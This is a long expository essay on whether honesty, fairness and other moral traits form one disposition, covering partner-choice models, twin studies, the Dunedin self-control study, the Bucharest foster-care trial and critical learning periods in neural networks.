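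Observers can extend this reasoning from one kind of behavior to another if the same motive affects both. A woman who returns a lost purse when she thinks nobody is watching probably cares about other people's interests, which should also make her less likely to cheat a business partner. Her honesty is much weaker evidence that she would be brave in a fight.

This gives people a reason to be consistent. If neighbors judge a man's honesty in business by how he treats his relatives, he will lose customers as well as his brother's help if he cheats his brother.

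Bob could try to be honest only when someone might notice. Suppose he gains 10 units each time he cheats, but one time in 50 someone sees him when he thinks he is unobserved, and he then loses partnerships worth 1,000. His expected loss each time is 1,000/50 = 20, twice the gain, so he would do better never to cheat. If there were no gossip and he lost only one partnership worth 100, the expected loss would be 2, and he would do better to cheat. Faking honesty is therefore worse than being honest only where such mistakes are fairly common and news of them spreads.

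Other people may also notice that Bob is calculating. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, people judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. They thought best of him when he chose the boy quickly, and less of him when he hesitated before making the same choice. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, people preferred him to take his time. Baumard and colleagues conclude that the most efficient way to seem moral may be to be moral.

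Favors can also reveal motives. Barclay and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, explain that a signal stays honest if sending it is worthwhile for honest senders but not for dishonest ones. For example, a man who expects to live beside his neighbor for 20 years has more to gain from helping to rebuild her barn than a man who plans to leave next month, so she can take his help as evidence that he values her future.

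People are better at recognizing a cheat when they know him well. In a study that Baumard and colleagues describe, 122 students from six school classes divided money anonymously and then guessed how generous their classmates had been. They did better than chance, and were more accurate about friends and disliked classmates than about the others. But *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* reports that people who had just met and talked could not tell which of the others would cheat them. This result is only a modest objection to the theory, because our ancestors mostly dealt with people they knew, but it suggests that faking is easy among strangers.

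### Cooperating without checking the cost

Most people would rather have a friend who agrees to help at once than one who first asks how long it will take. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this preference with a mathematical model. In a version with invented numbers, Maria and Tom each gain 1 unit for every month they work together, and the partnership would last ten months on average. Each month Maria can cheat. She would usually gain 2 units by cheating, but one month in ten she would gain 20, more than she can expect from the whole partnership. If she cheats, Tom loses 15.

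If Maria checks what each opportunity is worth, she will cheat when one is worth 20. Tom can then expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6 units a month, so he should leave a partner who checks, even if she has never cheated. If she doesn't check, he gains 1 unit a month and stays. Maria also benefits from not checking, because she gets about 10 units over the partnership, whereas if she checked she would get 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 units on average before Tom left.

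Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested this idea in two online experiments. Participants decided whether to pay to help another player, and an observer then decided how much money to trust them with. In one experiment, participants could look up the exact cost before they decided. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they had decided. Observers trusted the uncalculating helpers more, and these helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

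However, an attempt to replicate the work failed. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) repeated one central test from each of 26 papers, including the one by Jordan and colleagues. Their original test had 735 participants, and the replication had 1,826. The new effect was not statistically significant, and it was significantly smaller than the original. The new sample had a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original, so the failure is unlikely to be bad luck. The project did not retest the paper's other results. It remains plausible that people trust those who don't calculate, but there is now little reason to be confident that people stop calculating to win trust.

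### How attention and consistency evolve together

Partner choice depends on past behavior predicting future behavior. Observers would learn nothing by watching if everyone behaved at random, and consistency would earn no reward without observers. Wolf, Van Doorn and Weissing (2011), in *On the coevolution of social responsiveness and behavioural consistency*, modeled how consistency and attention to others' past behavior could evolve together.

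One example is the hawk-dove game, in which two animals meet over food. A hawk fights for the food, while a dove shares it with another dove but gives way to a hawk. If the food is worth 3 units and an injury is worth −10, two hawks that meet average −3.5 each, because each has an even chance of winning the food or being injured.

| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for playing hawk | −3.5 | 3 |
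| Payoff for playing dove | 0 | 1.5 |

Playing hawk works better than playing dove when hawks are rare and worse when they are common. The two strategies do equally well when animals play hawk in 30% of encounters, with an average payoff of 1.05. At first it doesn't matter whether 30% of the animals always play hawk or every animal plays hawk 30% of the time. In the simulations, populations drifted toward the second arrangement, in which no animal is consistent.

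Mutations still leave small differences between animals. Suppose half of them play hawk 20% of the time and the other half 40%. A watcher sees what its opponent did in the opponent's last encounter and does the opposite, playing dove against an animal that just played hawk. This raises the watcher's average payoff from 1.05 to 1.10, so watchers will spread if the effort of watching lowers their payoff by less than 0.05 per encounter.

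Once watchers are common, predictable animals do better. An animal that always plays hawk gets 3 from every watcher, because the watcher gives way. One that always plays dove gets 0 but avoids injury. An animal that plays hawk at random 30% of the time averages −0.15, because it sometimes attacks a watcher that expected a dove. In the simulations, the population ended up with watchers, consistent hawks and consistent doves. Hawks did not take over, because the more common they became, the more often they fought each other.

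Consistent hawks do very well by bullying the watchers, so being predictable does not make an individual good. The outcome is similar for honesty. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* describes a game in which some players give up part of their payoff to learn how trustworthy others have been. Trustworthy and untrustworthy types end up coexisting. This helps explain why people differ at all, and honesty could not correlate with other traits if everyone were equally honest.

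The hawk-dove model explains consistency in one behavior but not why different behaviors go together. *The evolution of animal 'personalities'* (Weissing, Wolf and van Doorn, 2010) summarizes another model from the same group that does link different behaviors. An animal with a good territory has more to lose than one with a poor territory, so it should be more cautious toward both predators and rivals. A good reputation might have the same effect in people. Someone with many loyal partners has more to lose from any misconduct, whether a lie, a theft or a brawl.

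### Separate systems for separate problems

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, divides morality into at least five parts. It proposes that care evolved to protect children, fairness to make exchange possible, loyalty to hold groups together and respect for authority to manage rank, and that sanctity began as a way to avoid disease. The theory calls care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together.

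Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation starts from the problems that game theorists study. *Modular morals*, by Wilkinson, Curry and colleagues, lists seven areas: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property rights. Heroism and deference correspond to the hawk and dove strategies for settling a conflict. Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory* criticizes Haidt's list from this point of view, partly because the list has no separate foundation for helping relatives or respecting property.

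Different systems can conflict. A manager who hires her unemployed nephew is loyal to her family but unfair to a better candidate. Warneken points out in *From partner choice to equity* that people often set aside what someone has earned to help someone in need. If shares are proportional to work, a hungry neighbor who did no work deserves none of the harvest, yet most people would feed him. Baumard and colleagues' account of partner choice explains why people divide shares in proportion to work better than it explains why they would feed the neighbor.

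Baumard and colleagues expect partner choice to favor fairness, but not self-sacrifice, purity or piety, which make little difference to someone's value as a partner and may have evolved for other reasons. They do not claim that one disposition covers all of morality, so the disagreement is about how many virtues go together and how closely.

### Testing children's honesty

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May made an early attempt to test whether moral character is one disposition or many. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren seemingly safe opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, pupils marked their own papers with an answer key, not knowing that the researchers had already copied their answers. In another, children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so difficult that a high score almost certainly meant peeking.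 A third gave them a puzzle containing coins they could pocket.

Hartshorne and May gave children several tests of honesty. Scores on pairs of tests correlated at only about 0.23 on average, so scores on one test accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores on another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a set of habits tied to particular situations and not a general trait.

But a single test is a poor measure of a child's honesty. A boy may cheat in arithmetic because he is bad at it, or leave the coins alone because he has pocket money. Such accidents matter less in an average of several tests. If single tests correlate at r, two sets of k tests will correlate at:

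k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.23 and nine tests in each set, this gives 2.07/2.84, or 0.73. So children do differ in their general honesty, even though a single act is weak evidence of it. When Roger Burton reanalyzed the more reliable tests in 1963, he found that one factor accounted for 35% to 43% of the variation. This is about what we should expect from such low correlations. If six tests all correlate at 0.25, one factor will account for 37.5% of their variation.

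These results are hard to explain under either theory. All the tests measured honesty, so their results should have agreed more even if people had a separate system for honesty alone. The results also weaken the argument about reputation, because an observer who saw a child peek at the circles would have learned little about whether the same child would steal coins. Gossip could still be useful, because it combines many observations of the same person.

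### Do the foundations share their genes?

Twin studies can test whether the same genes influence different parts of morality. Zakharin and Bates (2022) analyzed answers to questions about the five moral foundations from two samples of twins, 2,020 people in all. They tested whether the foundations and their individualizing and binding groups are heritable, and whether each foundation has genetic influences of its own.

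The best model had several levels. It needed a general factor for moral concern of every kind, which was 40% heritable. The individualizing factor was 49% heritable and the binding factor 66%. Care, fairness and sanctity also had genetic influences of their own, but the study found no clear sign of such influences for loyalty and authority. So the data fit neither a single genetic factor nor five unrelated ones.

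The general factor may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires. Some people rate everything as important, and this habit could be heritable. It would raise the correlations among all five foundations even if the moral concerns themselves were unrelated.

In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017), Kevin Smith and colleagues found little evidence that moral foundations are heritable. They also found that people's answers to the questionnaire changed considerably over time. If the questionnaire measures passing opinions as well as lasting traits, a study that uses it only once will tend to underestimate heritability.

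Curry's theory also has some genetic support. Health & Medicine Week's *Modular Morals* (2024) summarizes a large twin study of his seven areas, in which several heritable mechanisms influenced moral values and models with fewer than seven factors fit poorly. But the factors in a seven-factor model can still correlate, so this result does not show that the seven areas are independent.

All three studies measured what people value, while Hartshorne and May measured what children did. A man can sincerely believe that fairness matters and still cheat on his taxes. Shared genes for moral opinions are therefore only indirect evidence about moral behavior.

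### A general dark disposition

Questionnaire studies of bad character suggest more unity. In *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018), Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler studied nine traits, including narcissism, psychopathy, sadism, spitefulness and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people). In four studies with more than 2,500 people, they found that a single factor, D, accounted for much of what the traits shared. They define D as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or seeking harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

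Some of this unity comes from the choice of traits. All nine involve putting oneself before others in some way, and several of the questionnaires ask about similar behavior. A factor for selfishness was therefore likely to appear, just as a factor for athletic ability would appear in tests of sprinting, jumping and hurdling. If Moshagen and colleagues had included cowardice, disloyalty and disrespect for tradition, a single factor might have fit much less well.

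D seems to include more than a willingness to profit at other people's expense. A spiteful person may give up money to hurt someone, and a sadist may get nothing from cruelty except enjoyment. Moshagen and colleagues count such enjoyment as a benefit, which keeps their definition consistent but makes it harder to test, because almost anything a person chooses to do could then count as benefiting them. A better test is to offer people one chance to profit dishonestly without hurting anyone they can see, and another to hurt someone at their own expense. If the same people take both, D includes more than greed.

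D may also be partly a new name for low honesty-humility, a trait that personality psychologists already measure and that combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Gordon Hodson and colleagues estimated in 2018 that honesty-humility correlates at −0.95 with what narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism have in common. The psychologists who proposed D reply that their factor also includes justifying beliefs, such as that victims deserve what they get.

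Either way, D is good evidence that exploitation, deceit and callousness go together. These are the faults that someone choosing a partner would most want to avoid, so the result fits the theory of Baumard and colleagues. But D doesn't show that loyalty, courage or piety belong to the same disposition. For example, a gangster can score high on D and still be loyal to his mother and willing to die for his gang.

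### Could reputation tie separate systems together?

The two accounts may be compatible. Fairness, loyalty and care could have evolved as separate systems and then become correlated because they all affect a person's reputation. But reputational rewards for each virtue are not enough to produce this correlation. Suppose a village has 40 people with each combination of honesty and kindness. The table shows how many people in each group find partners under two rules.

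| | Each fault halves the chance | One fault is as bad as two |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and kind | 40 | 40 |
| Honest and unkind | 20 | 10 |
| Dishonest and kind | 20 | 10 |
| Dishonest and unkind | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation among those chosen | 0 | 0.30 |

The first rule makes both virtues more common but leaves them unrelated, while the second makes them correlated. People will follow something like the second rule if they treat one fault as proof of bad character in general. Their tendency to generalize can then help create the correlation they assume.

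If separate genes influence honesty and kindness, however, the inherited part of this correlation will probably be weak and fade once the selection stops, as in Zietsch and Sidari's simulations of life-history traits. Mate choice could help maintain it if honest people tend to marry kind people because each wants a good partner.

Reputation could also favor a motive that influences all the systems, such as guilt or concern about what others think. Genes that strengthen the motive would make a person fairer, more loyal and kinder at once. This would produce a general factor above several narrower ones. Zakharin and Bates found this pattern, but other causes could also produce it.

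The cluster might even include behavior that helps nobody. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) presents a model in which people decide whether to trust someone based on whether that person contributed to a group effort. In this model, contributing can win trust even if it doesn't help the group, because trustworthy people are more willing to make the sacrifice. Displays of loyalty that require sacrifice could win trust in the same way, and perhaps so could fasting or strict dress. This goes further than Baumard and colleagues, who expect piety to remain largely separate from fairness.

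Two findings would count against the idea that reputation ties the systems together. The first is that people don't generalize from one system to another when they judge someone. Researchers could tell participants that a man betrayed his sports team and then see whether they trust him less with money. If they don't, reputation would be unlikely to link loyalty with honesty. The second is that the traits correlate as strongly in communities where birth decides whom people work with and marry as in communities where people can choose their partners. That would be hard to explain if people learn to be consistent to protect their reputations, although it would not rule out a motive that evolved long ago.

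Studying how people behave in secret would help distinguish these two versions. If people are consistent only because they fear being found out, honesty and kindness should correlate less when nobody is watching. If partner choice produced a sincere motive like Ann's, the correlation should persist in private. Genetic comparisons within families would also help. A genetic correlation near 1 between fairness and loyalty would suggest that they were never separate systems, while one near zero would rule out a shared inherited motive.

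The evidence so far favors several partly separate moral dispositions, with a modest general tendency across them. The link is clearest among traits that affect whether someone exploits other people, and partner choice is a plausible cause. But poor self-control could also make moral traits appear linked. A child who cheats, hits and breaks promises may have a normal sense of fairness and normal concern for others, but find it hard to resist temptation.

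## Childhood self-control and adult outcomes in the Dunedin study

Poor self-control can connect seemingly unrelated problems, such as lung disease, debt and a criminal record. The best-known evidence comes from the Dunedin Study, which has followed 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, between April 1972 and March 1973. In 2011, Terrie Moffitt, Avshalom Caspi and their colleagues reported that self-control in childhood predicted the participants' health, finances and criminal records at age 32. Duke University's *A gradient of childhood-self control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011) summarizes the findings. At 32, 96% of the surviving members still took part, which matters because people whose lives go badly are often the first to drop out of such studies.

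### From childhood ratings to adult lives

Parents, teachers and research staff rated the children at various ages from 3 to 11, and the older children also answered questions about themselves. The ratings covered acting without thinking, trouble waiting for a turn, low tolerance of frustration and giving up easily. The researchers combined the ratings and the children's answers into one score. Moffitt (2012), in *Children's Self-Control and the Health and Wealth of their Nation*, points out that every child shows poor self-control at some point. A child therefore received a low score only if they behaved this way at several ages and in several settings.

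At 32, the study members had physical examinations and blood tests for five kinds of health problem, including gum disease, poor airflow in the lungs and metabolic abnormalities such as obesity. They answered questions about money and drugs, and people who knew them well also reported on them. The researchers also searched court records in New Zealand and Australia. *Comments on "Crime and the Family"* (Moffitt and Ross, 2011) compares the fifth of the children with the most self-control to the fifth with the least.

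| Outcome by age 32 | Most self-control | Least self-control |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple health problems | 11% | 27% |
| Dependence on several substances | 3% | 10% |
| Low-status job | 24% | 46% |
| Criminal conviction | 13% | 43% |

Outcomes got worse at every step down the self-control scale, and even children somewhat above average did worse than those at the top, so a small group of very troubled children can't explain the results. But more than half of the lowest fifth had no conviction. The conviction rate was 43% in that fifth and 24% in the whole group, so the lowest fifth accounted for only about 36% of the people with convictions (0.2 × 0.43/0.24).

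Children with good self-control tended to have higher IQs and better-off parents, which could explain their better outcomes as adults. But after the researchers adjusted for both, low self-control still predicted poor health, substance dependence, financial problems and crime, and it predicted financial problems better than either IQ or social class did. The pattern was similar among girls, children from high-income families and children without an ADHD diagnosis.

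When study members had a three-year-old, the researchers filmed parent and child together. Experts who knew nothing else about the parents rated those with low childhood self-control as less warm and less sensitive to the child's needs. Moffitt (2022), in *Early Childhood*, reports that differences remained at age 45, when 94% of the surviving members took part. The fifth with the lowest childhood self-control scored about one standard deviation higher than the highest fifth on a measure of accelerated aging, which Moffitt equates with looking 5.8 years older.

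### Why the marshmallow test predicts so little

The psychologist Walter Mischel used a much quicker measure of self-control, now known as the marshmallow test. An experimenter offers a young child a small treat now or a larger one if the child waits until the experimenter returns. Mischel found that children who waited longer went on to score higher on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and to cope better with problems.

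Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan repeated the marshmallow test in 2018 with data from a larger and more varied group of American children. Among those whose mothers had not completed college, academic achievement at 15 was about 0.1 standard deviations higher for each extra minute a child had waited at age four. This effect was half the size of the original and shrank by two-thirds after controls for family background, home environment and early ability. Most of it depended on whether a child could wait at least 20 seconds. In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Barragan-Jason, Atance and colleagues (2019) accept that waiting is a weaker predictor than psychologists had assumed.

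Researchers later followed 702 of the same children to age 26. The table shows how many standard deviations each adult outcome changed for every standard deviation of extra waiting time.

| Outcome at 26 | No controls | Controls for family background | Controls also for home, early ability and behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Body mass index | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
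| Alcohol and drug use | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Contact with police | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Impulsive behavior | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Waiting time did not predict drug use, police contact or even impulsiveness before the researchers controlled for anything. Controlling for too much therefore can't explain the lack of a link to these outcomes, though it is a reasonable concern because behavior at age four partly depends on self-control.

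The reason is probably the test rather than the children. Koepp and colleagues (2023) found that broad measures of behavior from the same American study and from a British one both predicted adult outcomes much as self-control did in Dunedin.

A broad measure averages out chance influences, such as whether a child is hungry or likes the treat. Suppose any two ratings of a child correlate at 0.3, and true self-control correlates at 0.4 with some adult outcome. A single rating will correlate with the outcome at only 0.4 × √0.3, or 0.22. The average of 15 ratings has a reliability of 4.5/5.2, or 0.87, by the formula used earlier for tests of honesty, so it will correlate with the outcome at 0.4 × √0.87, or 0.37.

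The American test also stopped after seven minutes, so it could not distinguish among the 56% of children who waited that long. The children took it at age four and a half, while the Dunedin ratings continued to age 11.

A broad measure makes it harder to tell which part of it predicts the outcomes. Many of the Dunedin questions came from a general questionnaire about behavior problems, so a low score could partly reflect aggression and disobedience. Fergusson, Boden and Horwood, in *Childhood self-control and adult outcomes*, tested this with 1,265 children born in 1977 in Christchurch, another New Zealand city. Their similar measure of self-control predicted 13 of 14 outcomes up to age 30, both before and after they adjusted for sex, class and IQ. When they also adjusted for conduct problems between the ages of 6 and 10, it clearly predicted only four: violent crime, reliance on welfare,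 income and getting a university degree.

Self-control may still matter for the other outcomes. It correlated at −0.76 with conduct problems, so few children were high or low in both, and the data provide little evidence about those who were. If poor self-control causes conduct problems, adjusting for conduct problems also removes part of self-control's real effect. But the results do show that the traits that predict adult trouble already form a cluster in childhood, and "self-control" names one part of that cluster.

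### How a cascade creates a cluster

In a developmental cascade, an early trait or problem changes later circumstances, which then change further traits. In Dunedin, teenagers who had been low in self-control as children were more likely to start smoking, leave school without qualifications and have an unplanned baby. Moffitt, in an account published by the Dunedin Study, calls these mistakes "snares" because their effects can last a lifetime. *Childhood Self-Control Predicts Smoking Throughout Life* (Daly, Egan and colleagues, 2016) found that teachers' ratings of children's self-control also predicted whether they smoked as adults in two British studies with 21,132 members.

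Snares can create a cluster. Suppose that 60% of children with low self-control start smoking and 60% leave school early, compared with 20% for each among children with high self-control. Suppose also that smoking and leaving school are unrelated within each group.

| | Low self-control | High self-control | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes and leaves school early | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Only smokes | 24 | 16 | 40 |
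| Only leaves school early | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Neither | 16 | 64 | 80 |

Overall, half of the smokers leave school early, compared with a third of the nonsmokers. If smoking damages lungs and leaving school early lowers income, adults with bad lungs will tend to be poorer. Yet neither problem causes the other, and no gene or bodily process needs to affect both directly. The cluster also depends on circumstances. If teenagers couldn't get cigarettes, the impulsive ones would still leave school early, but their lungs would be no worse than anyone else's.

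The three snares accounted for only part of the link between childhood self-control and adult outcomes in Dunedin. People with low childhood self-control who didn't smoke, finished high school and had no teenage baby still did worse at 32. They may have run into other snares, or stayed impulsive and kept making bad decisions. The snares also may not have caused all of the part they account for, because a teenager who smokes at 15 probably also has poor self-control at 15, which could harm him later whether or not he smokes.

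Danish records offer a better test of one snare, leaving school early. Moffitt describes a comparison of siblings who had both become parents, only one of whom had completed secondary school. Those who had completed it were about a third as likely to be heavy users of health care and welfare or to have extensive criminal records. Their children were about a third as likely to appear on the child protection register. Leaving school early therefore probably causes some of the harm, though the siblings who left may already have had less self-control.

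Ann Masten and colleagues (2005) traced a different cascade in 205 American schoolchildren, whom they assessed at ages 8 to 12 and again after 7, 10 and 20 years. They controlled for how each child had been doing earlier, so they could test whether disruptive children fell further behind at school than their earlier results would predict. Children with more externalizing problems did worse at school by adolescence, and those who did worse at school had more internalizing problems, such as anxiety and depression, as young adults. Differences in IQ, parenting and social class did not explain either step.

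Such chains can connect traits as different as aggression and sadness, but each chain is usually weak. Suppose that one extra standard deviation of externalizing lowers school performance by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation lost at school raises later depression by 0.2. Through school, externalizing then raises depression by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. A strong correlation would need many such routes. *Testing for Within × Within and Between × Within Moderation* describes another possible route, in which a badly behaved child has trouble with other children, loses self-esteem and later develops emotional problems.

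In models like Masten's, lasting differences between people can also look like effects of one trait on another. *Developmental Cascades from Aggression to Internalizing Problems via Peer and Teacher Relationships* set out to correct this. If Sam is always both more aggressive and more anxious than Tom, his aggression at 10 will help predict his anxiety at 15 even if aggression has no effect on anxiety. Newer models, like the one in the Norwegian twin study described earlier, avoid this problem by comparing Sam's aggression and anxiety only with his own usual levels.

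Their results are mixed. According to *Cohort Profile*, a study of children in Zurich found that externalizing problems led to internalizing ones in this stricter sense, until adolescence. But the Norwegian study found no important effects between symptoms and personality, and *Developmental Trajectories of Internalizing and Externalizing Symptoms in Youth* cites a study in which children with more externalizing problems later had fewer internalizing ones. *Dynamic interplay of developing internalising and externalising mental health from early childhood* calls the evidence inconclusive, which seems right for this cascade.

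### Does low self-control cause the later problems?

Families differ in much more than income, and a chaotic home could cause both a child's poor self-control and his later problems. To address this, Moffitt and colleagues compared the twins within 504 same-sex fraternal pairs in Britain. Research staff rated each twin's self-control at age five. By 12, the twin with less self-control was more likely to have started smoking, to do badly at school and to behave antisocially. This remained true after the researchers controlled for birth weight and IQ. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Lasting Power of Patience* reports that the twins with less self-control still had more trouble with school, behavior and work when the researchers followed them to 18.

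These twins had the same parents, the same neighborhood and usually the same school, so differences between families cannot explain the results. Genes still could, because fraternal twins differ in about half of the genes that vary between people. *Investigating the association between family connectedness and self-control in adolescence* cites a meta-analysis by Willems and colleagues (2019) that estimated the heritability of self-control at 60%. If the shared home has no effect, the variation within fraternal pairs consists of half the genetic variation (0.30) and all of the remaining variation (0.40). Genes then account for 0.30/0.70, or about 43%, of the variation in self-control within pairs. Some of the same genes could also make a twin more likely to smoke or fight.

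Comparing identical twins would remove these genetic differences, but the twins can still have different illnesses, friends and teachers. Parents may also be harsher with the more impulsive twin, and that harshness could cause some of the later trouble.

Some children in the Dunedin Study gained self-control as they grew up, and they did better as adults than their early scores predicted. This suggests that the early score does not determine a child's future. It is weaker evidence that gaining self-control caused the better outcomes, because a good teacher or a calmer home could have improved both.

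Randomized trials are the best way to separate these possibilities. Algan and colleagues (2022) followed up a trial of a self-control program for boys with serious behavior problems and found large effects on their adult income and reliance on welfare. Watts and colleagues (2023), however, found no long-term effects of another early program. The Perry Preschool study randomly assigned very poor American children to two years of preschool. The program improved adult earnings and education and reduced crime, effects that Heckman and colleagues (2013) attributed largely to a fall in externalizing behavior.

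It is less clear what such programs should change. Watts suggests in HCPLive's *replication of marshmallow test reveals delayed gratification may be less predictive* that teaching children only to wait for rewards would probably have very small effects, and that targeting broader abilities makes more sense. Moffitt and Ross note that early preschool programs did not permanently raise IQ but did reduce teenage pregnancy, dropping out of school and delinquency. Such programs affect too many things at once to isolate the effect of self-control. But they made these snares less common without changing anyone's genes, so circumstances probably help maintain the adult cluster, even if much of it begins with inherited differences in restraint.

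## Early deprivation in Romania and the order of training in language models

Under Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist dictator until 1989, many children spent their first years in state institutions with too little food, poor hygiene and almost no individual attention. The children in the Perry Preschool study, by contrast, were poor but went home to their families each day. Researchers have followed some of the Romanian children who left institutions, and their findings help to show whether bad conditions can produce a cluster of problems and whether the same conditions do more harm at one age than at another.

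A sensitive period is a stage at which experience has larger or more lasting effects than it would at another time. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, distinguish this from a critical period, after which the effects are irreversible. For example, a newly hatched duckling learns to follow whatever moves past it, but if nothing moves past it in time, it never learns. Human infants are probably more flexible. Those who miss the usual age for becoming attached to a caregiver may still do so later, but with difficulty.

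### The Bucharest trial

Nelson and his colleagues began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project in 2001. It remains the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions, according to *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, which combines nearly 20 years of results. The researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months and drew slips of paper from a hat to decide which half would go to foster care. Bucharest had very few foster families, so they recruited 56 and had social workers support them regularly.

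The other children received the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution. The researchers never kept a child there, and by age 18 all but 13 of this group had moved to families. The analysis still counts every child in their randomly assigned group, so it probably understates the difference between growing up in a family and in an institution. The table gives the average effect of foster care from infancy to late adolescence, in standard deviations.

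| Outcome | Effect of foster care | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to seek or accept comfort (reactive attachment disorder) | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| IQ | +0.39 | +0.16 to +0.63 |
| Excessive friendliness with strangers (disinhibited social engagement) | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Physical growth | +0.28 | +0.07 to +0.48 |
| Internalizing problems | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
| Externalizing problems other than ADHD | −0.15 | −0.32 to +0.05 |
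| Brain electrical activity | +0.06 | −0.16 to +0.29 |
| ADHD symptoms | −0.05 | −0.24 to +0.15 |

Foster care helped most with attachment and IQ, although its designers had not aimed to raise IQ. It made no clear difference to ADHD. It had almost no effect on other externalizing problems in early childhood but reduced them in adolescence. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports a similar benefit at 16. Traits that usually cluster, such as ADHD and other externalizing problems, can therefore respond differently to the same improvement in a child's life.

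Caregivers reported most of the symptoms, and foster parents may describe children more favorably than institution staff do. This could exaggerate the effects on attachment, but not those on IQ and growth.

### Does earlier placement help more?

The children who went to foster care were between 7 and 33 months old when they moved. Those who moved earlier did better at first. Nelson and colleagues report that, to get the most benefit, children had to move by 12 months for repetitive movements, by 15 months for language, and by 24 months for secure attachment and for IQ at four and a half.

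Some of these differences lasted. For example, children who had moved before 24 months had healthier cortisol responses to stress at age 12, but the difference in IQ had disappeared by age 8. Across cognitive, physical and brain measures, the standardized effect of later placement shrank from −0.23 at age three and a half to −0.09 at 16, which is not clearly different from zero.

We would expect this fading if total time in a family matters more than the age at which it starts. At four and a half, a child placed at 12 months has had 42 months of family life and a child placed at 30 months has had 24, so the first has had 75% more. By 16 the totals are 180 and 162 months, a difference of only 11%. The children placed later may also have caught up through other brain pathways, as Nelson and colleagues suggest.

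The evidence on age is weaker than the main result, because the study randomized who got a foster home but not how old they were when they moved. It also can't show what happens to children who leave institutions at five or ten, since everyone in the foster group moved before age three.

### Problems that persisted together

British families adopted other Romanian children after Ceaușescu's fall. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) followed 165 of them until they were 22 to 25, along with 52 children adopted within Britain. The 67 Romanians who had spent less than six months in an institution had about as few problems as the British adoptees.

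The 98 who had stayed longer had high rates of autism symptoms, inattention and overactivity, and excessive friendliness with strangers, all of which persisted into adulthood. Low IQ was also common at age six but had fallen to normal rates by adulthood. Emotional problems were no more common than usual at six, but by adulthood they were three to four times as common as in the other groups. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* attributes this rise to a developmental cascade in which the early problems led to unemployment and poor friendships.

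The early problems often overlapped, but not in a fixed pattern. More than a fifth of the children with long stays had at least two of these problems during childhood and adolescence, and every possible pair occurred in at least one child. Another 21% had none at any age.

Deprivation is the most likely common cause of the trait cluster. The fall of the regime largely determined when children could leave, so those who left sooner were not simply the healthier ones. Birthweight also did not differ clearly between children with short and long stays. Many children died in the institutions, so those who survived the longest stays may have been hardier, yet they did worst. An effect of deprivation is compatible with twin studies, which usually find little effect of the shared home, because those studies mostly compare ordinary homes. Ordinary homes differ from each other far less than a Romanian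 institution differs from a prosperous British family.

The problems may also respond to the same help. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, found that adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special educational support by age 11 later improved more on all three persistent problems and on IQ. The link remained after adjusting for the length of deprivation. However, children with more severe symptoms received more help and had more room to improve, which may explain part of the link.

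### Timing or total exposure?

Most of the children entered institutions soon after birth, so those who left at a later age had also been there longer. The six-month threshold could therefore reflect either a sensitive period or the length of the deprivation.

Suppose Elena spends her first 12 months in an institution and Mihai spends his first 24 months there. Mihai will be worse off if every month does equal harm, but also if only the second year matters. To tell these explanations apart, we need someone like Ioana, who lives with her family for a year and then spends 12 months in an institution. She should do about as well as Elena if only total exposure matters, and about as badly as Mihai if the second year is a sensitive period.

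The Romanian studies include few children like Ioana. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the timing of deprivation from its duration, and *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* describes the same difficulty in research on institutional care generally. The risk did jump for children who stayed between 6 and 12 months, but perhaps infants can withstand about six months of neglect whenever it happens.

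### Early training in neural networks

Researchers can run this missing comparison on neural networks, which include language models, because they control what a network receives and when. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to recognize objects in small photographs. They imitated a cataract by blurring the photographs at the start of training, then gave every network the same amount of further training on sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes through the photographs, the network never became as accurate as one trained only on sharp photographs, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors.

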